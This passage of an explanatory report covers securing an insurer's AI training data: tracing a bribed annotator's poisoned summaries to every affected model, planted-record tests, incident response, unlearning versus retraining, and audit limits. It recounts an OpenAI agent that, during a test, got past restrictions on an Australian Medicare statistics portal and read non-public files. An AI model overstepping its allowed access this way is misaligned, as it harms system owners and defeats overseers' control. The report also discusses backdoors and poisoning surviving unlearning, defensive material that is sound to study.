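2. The log of training runs lists three models that used one of those sets or an early part of them.
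3. The model store shows that the implementation team compressed one of the three, and that the compressed copy is live.
4. The scientists have just trained next year's model partly on summaries that the live model wrote and staff confirmed. The letter itself isn't in that training set, but its influence may be.

| Model | Link to the letter | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Trial model | Trained on the first six batches | Exploration environment |
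| Main model | Trained on all 20,000 summaries | Model store |
| Compressed copy | Made from the main model | Live, with 900 users |
| Fire-claims model | Trained on the set of 500 | Exploration environment |
| Next year's model | Trained on the live model's summaries | Awaiting release |

After 20 minutes the engineer has found five models, but she can't tell from the records whether the records are complete. A second engineer therefore searches every stored dataset and shared drive, without using the records, for a distinctive sentence from the letter. He finds it in a scientist's private folder, along with a sixth model that the scientist trained on the data there. The insurer fails the test, although the first engineer was quick and made no mistakes. The scientist registers the folder, and the platform team changes the scheduler to reject any dataset that isn't registered.

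One successful trace would not have shown much. If one letter in ten had a missing link, a single trace would pass 90% of the time, and the insurer would need 29 traces for a 95% chance of finding a gap. A program can do the lookups overnight. People should choose a few of the letters by hand, including one that entered through the logs and one whose customer later withdrew permission, because gaps are more likely on unusual routes.

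Tracing the running model back to its sources finds different faults. The security officer starts with the file that is running, because the copy in the store may differ. He computes the running file's fingerprint, finds the training recipe, and checks that the dataset and starting model still exist under their recorded fingerprints. Then he phones one of the approvers and asks what she looked at. If she can't remember and wrote nothing down, the insurer has her signature but no evidence of a review.

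### Cutting off a vendor and planting fakes

The vendor test measures the time from the phone call until the last credential fails. Closing an account often leaves open sessions running, so an annotator should already be reading a letter when the test begins. Cutting off access within fifteen minutes is fast enough to stop a thief who is waiting for next week's batch. It won't stop one who copies everything immediately, because 4,000 letters take up about 12 megabytes and could be copied in 12 seconds at 1 megabyte per second. The batches and the block on downloads have to protect against immediate copying.

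The security team can use planted records to test the checks on data. It could write 100 fake identifiers into invented letters, using account numbers that belong to nobody, and count how many the detector removes. If the team allows up to three misses, a detector with a true catch rate of 99% will fail only about 2% of the time, and one with a true catch rate of 90% will pass less than 1% of the time.

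The 20 false summaries each mention an inspection that isn't in the claim file. If the checks catch all 20, the true catch rate could still be as low as 86%, so the insurer should combine the results of several rounds. It should also record which check caught each fake. If the claims handler found most of them by sampling and the automatic comparison found none, the comparison is broken, even if the total looks fine.

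The planted records mustn't reach the model, so the head of security keeps a list of them and the training program removes them just before training starts. A serious limit of planted records is that they only imitate faults somebody has already imagined. Nobody would have planted "liability accepted" before the insurer understood the problem.

### Who leads when a fault crosses teams

Suppose the insurer learns that the repair firm bribed an annotator. The fault started at the vendor and passed through the data and science teams into the implementation team's software. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) gives an example of how to divide the work of responding. An incident commander is accountable for declaring the incident, taking a model offline and producing the report afterwards. Legal and compliance staff are accountable for statements to outsiders,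 which the communications team writes. An AI engineer does most of the practical work and is accountable for the technical investigation.

The insurer's head of security already leads every incident, so he is the commander. The engineer's role is harder to assign, because a scientist, an implementation engineer or a platform engineer could fill it, and the one who knows the faulty part best may have built it. The commander should appoint the lead investigator from another team, who can then question the builder. In the case of the bribed annotator, a platform engineer would be a suitable lead investigator.

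The response could then go as follows.

1. **Copy the evidence.** The platform team saves the live weights, the instructions and the logs before anyone changes them. The coalition's framework puts this ahead of containment. It also asks firms to keep the model's original outputs, because the same letter may produce a different summary next time.
2. **Stop the model.** The implementation team can go back to the previous version only if that version didn't learn from the same annotator. Otherwise the fault comes back with it.
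3. **Replace credentials.** The annotator's account closes immediately. If malicious software had caused the fault, the engineers would cancel every credential on the machine and issue new ones only after rebuilding it, since a thief could read the new ones too.
4. **Withdraw the other models.** The data engineers trace all 167 of his summaries forwards, including to models that learned from the live model's output.
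5. **Correct the decisions.** Claims handlers recheck every payment to the repair firm.

A technical team could easily forget the last step. Withdrawing the model leaves its 300 false summaries in the claim files, where staff may rely on them for years.

The framework includes sample playbooks, which are step-by-step procedures that a program can partly run. The one for poisoned training data scans the data for anomalies, asks a person to confirm the result and then ends without finding the affected models, so the insurer has to write that step itself. The Coalition for Secure AI's advice on practising the response is more useful. It recommends a discussion exercise every quarter, hands-on drills in which the team measures its response times, and a review within one or two weeks of resolving an incident.

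Official guidance may improve, as NIST plans two streams of work on AI incidents, one on attacks and one on misuse and malfunction. The "liability accepted" fault would fit neither stream very well, because nobody attacked the system and the second stream concentrates on national security and public safety.

### Retraining or removing the data's influence

After withdrawing the models, the insurer can train a replacement from the downloaded model on the other 19,833 summaries. This removes the annotator's influence completely if the list of his work is complete and the insurer also excludes the false summaries in the logs. The training run costs about £100, and the tests and approvals might take a week.

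Large laboratories have more reason to look for an alternative to retraining because their training runs cost far more. One alternative is **machine unlearning**, which tries to remove the influence of particular records from a finished model. A common method trains the model to get worse at reproducing the bad records, while also training it on good ones to preserve its other abilities.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, even with a fairly large amount of computing.

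Compressing a model can also restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. After unlearning with methods designed to preserve general ability, the models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. After compression to 4 bits per weight, they kept 83%. One explanation is that unlearning makes only small changes to the weights, and rounding erases many of those changes. The insurer's engineers also compress the weights to 4 bits, so a test on the uncompressed model could give them false confidence.

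Newer methods may do better than these. Corrective training weakened a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' tests, but its remaining success rate of up to 30% is far too high for software that influences payments. Retraining is clearly better for a model as cheap to train as the insurer's. If a model is very expensive to retrain, unlearning might serve as a temporary measure while the developer limits what the model can do.

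Either way, somebody should try to reproduce the fault before the model is put back into use, as the coalition's framework recommends. The implementation team could write 100 letters that mention the repair firm but no inspection, and have the model summarize them. If none of the summaries states that an inspection took place, the true rate of this error is probably below 3%.

### The Medicare portal and 83 days of delay

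A case from Australia shows where delays occur when a fault involves more than one organisation. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending as part of a test. The agent got past restrictions on a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and read files that weren't public. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the government said it did not believe it had accessed any personal information.

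Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. All dates are in Australian time.

| Event | Date | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gets into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
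| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the weakness | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office hears | About 19 September | 92 |

The figure in most reports is 84 days. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency after agent* counts from 18 June, the American date when the agent got in, to 10 September, the Australian date when the email arrived. The gap is 83 days if both dates are taken from the same country.

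OpenAI attributed the time between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. That period lasted about 29 days. Another 54 days, almost two-thirds of the total, had passed before OpenAI discovered the incident, and it did so only through a review of past test and training runs. Government systems also missed the breach, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

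This matters for the insurer's contract, which gives the vendor 24 hours to send a warning after it suspects a breach. The same rule would have brought OpenAI's notice forward by four weeks, but the Australians would still have waited 55 days. A notice deadline doesn't speed up detection, so the insurer should measure detection time and notice time separately.

The email then sat unread for almost 36 hours. OpenAI had sent it at 2.42 a.m. to a mailbox where the public reports security faults. Staff checked the mailbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes. The insurer can easily test for this by asking the vendor to send a practice warning in the middle of the night. The test passes if somebody who can switch off the summariser replies within an hour, not counting automatic replies.

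### What certificates and audits examine

Instead of taking part in these tests, the labelling vendor may offer an outside assessment, usually a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor gives an opinion on a company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. Type 1 covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while Type 2 covers how they worked over a period, typically several months. ISO 27001 certifies a company's system for managing information security. An auditor examines only what is in scope, which usually doesn't include tracing a letter to a model.

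LiteLLM, whose infected software let an intruder into Mercor, advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that a compliance company called Delve had handled the earlier certification work. Delve was by then facing serious accusations. In *Delve*, an anonymous whistleblower called DeepDelver alleged that the company gave customers made-up evidence of board meetings and tests, and that auditors approved nearly identical reports without real checks. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises further allegations, including that audit conclusions were written before the observation period had ended, and that reports marked controls as effective when evidence of access reviews, logging or incident tests was missing.

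Delve denies this. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve says it doesn't conduct audits or issue compliance reports, which it elsewhere describes as the work of independent, licensed firms. It calls its documents standard templates, and in a later post it accuses the whistleblower of fabricating claims and choosing screenshots selectively. It also offered customers free repeat audits. No court or regulator appears to have settled the dispute, and nobody appears to have shown that Delve's work contributed to the attack on LiteLLM.

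Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM would seek new certification through a different compliance company, with independent auditors. LiteLLM has since published an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report.

Even an honest report has limits. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* suggests asking what the report covers, when the testing took place, what has changed since and how independent the auditor was. If the vendor's report covers January to June, and the vendor moved the insurer's letters to a new labelling system in August, the auditor never saw that system. The head of data should also ask for one piece of the underlying evidence, such as the latest access review with the accounts it removed, which a vendor that does these reviews can find in minutes.

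More formal assessment is coming. ETSI's TS 104 216 covers conformity assessment, which means deciding whether something meets a standard. An assessor can't make up for gaps in the standard, however, and ETSI's baseline document doesn't require independent testers. Illinois will require audits from 2028. This will make them harder to skip, but customers will still have to ask what an audit covers and who chose the auditor.

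### How common these controls are

Surveys suggest that firms are doing more to secure AI, though the surveys mostly measure activity rather than results. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, produced with Accenture, surveyed roughly 800 people and found that the share whose organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools rose from 37% to 64% in a year. An organisation could answer yes even if nobody read the assessments.

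IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* comes closer to measuring protection. The Ponemon Institute did the research, and IBM, which sells security products, sponsored it. Of 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach, 13% (about 78) reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those (about 76) said they lacked proper access controls for AI. Without a comparison with organisations that had no AI breach, this doesn't show that missing controls caused the breaches, since those organisations may have lacked the controls just as often.

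Counting records directly is more reliable than asking managers. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face had a training dataset listed, so an outsider usually couldn't begin to trace a model back to its data. Companies may keep better records in private, but no survey appears to have asked them whether they can trace a piece of data to every model trained on it, or how long they take to shut out a supplier.
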